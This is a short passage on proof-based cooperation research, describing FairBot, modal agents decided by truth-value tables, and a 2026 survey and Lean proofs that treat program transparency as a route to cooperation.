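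Work on proof-based cooperation has also continued outside MIRI. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents FairBot's cooperation as a proof of concept that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people can't. It cites the Lean proofs of Duclaux and colleagues, whose programs need a separate proof for each pair. For modal agents, a few columns of truth values are enough to decide the outcome, whether the agents are playing a dilemma, choosing a meeting place or facing a predictor.
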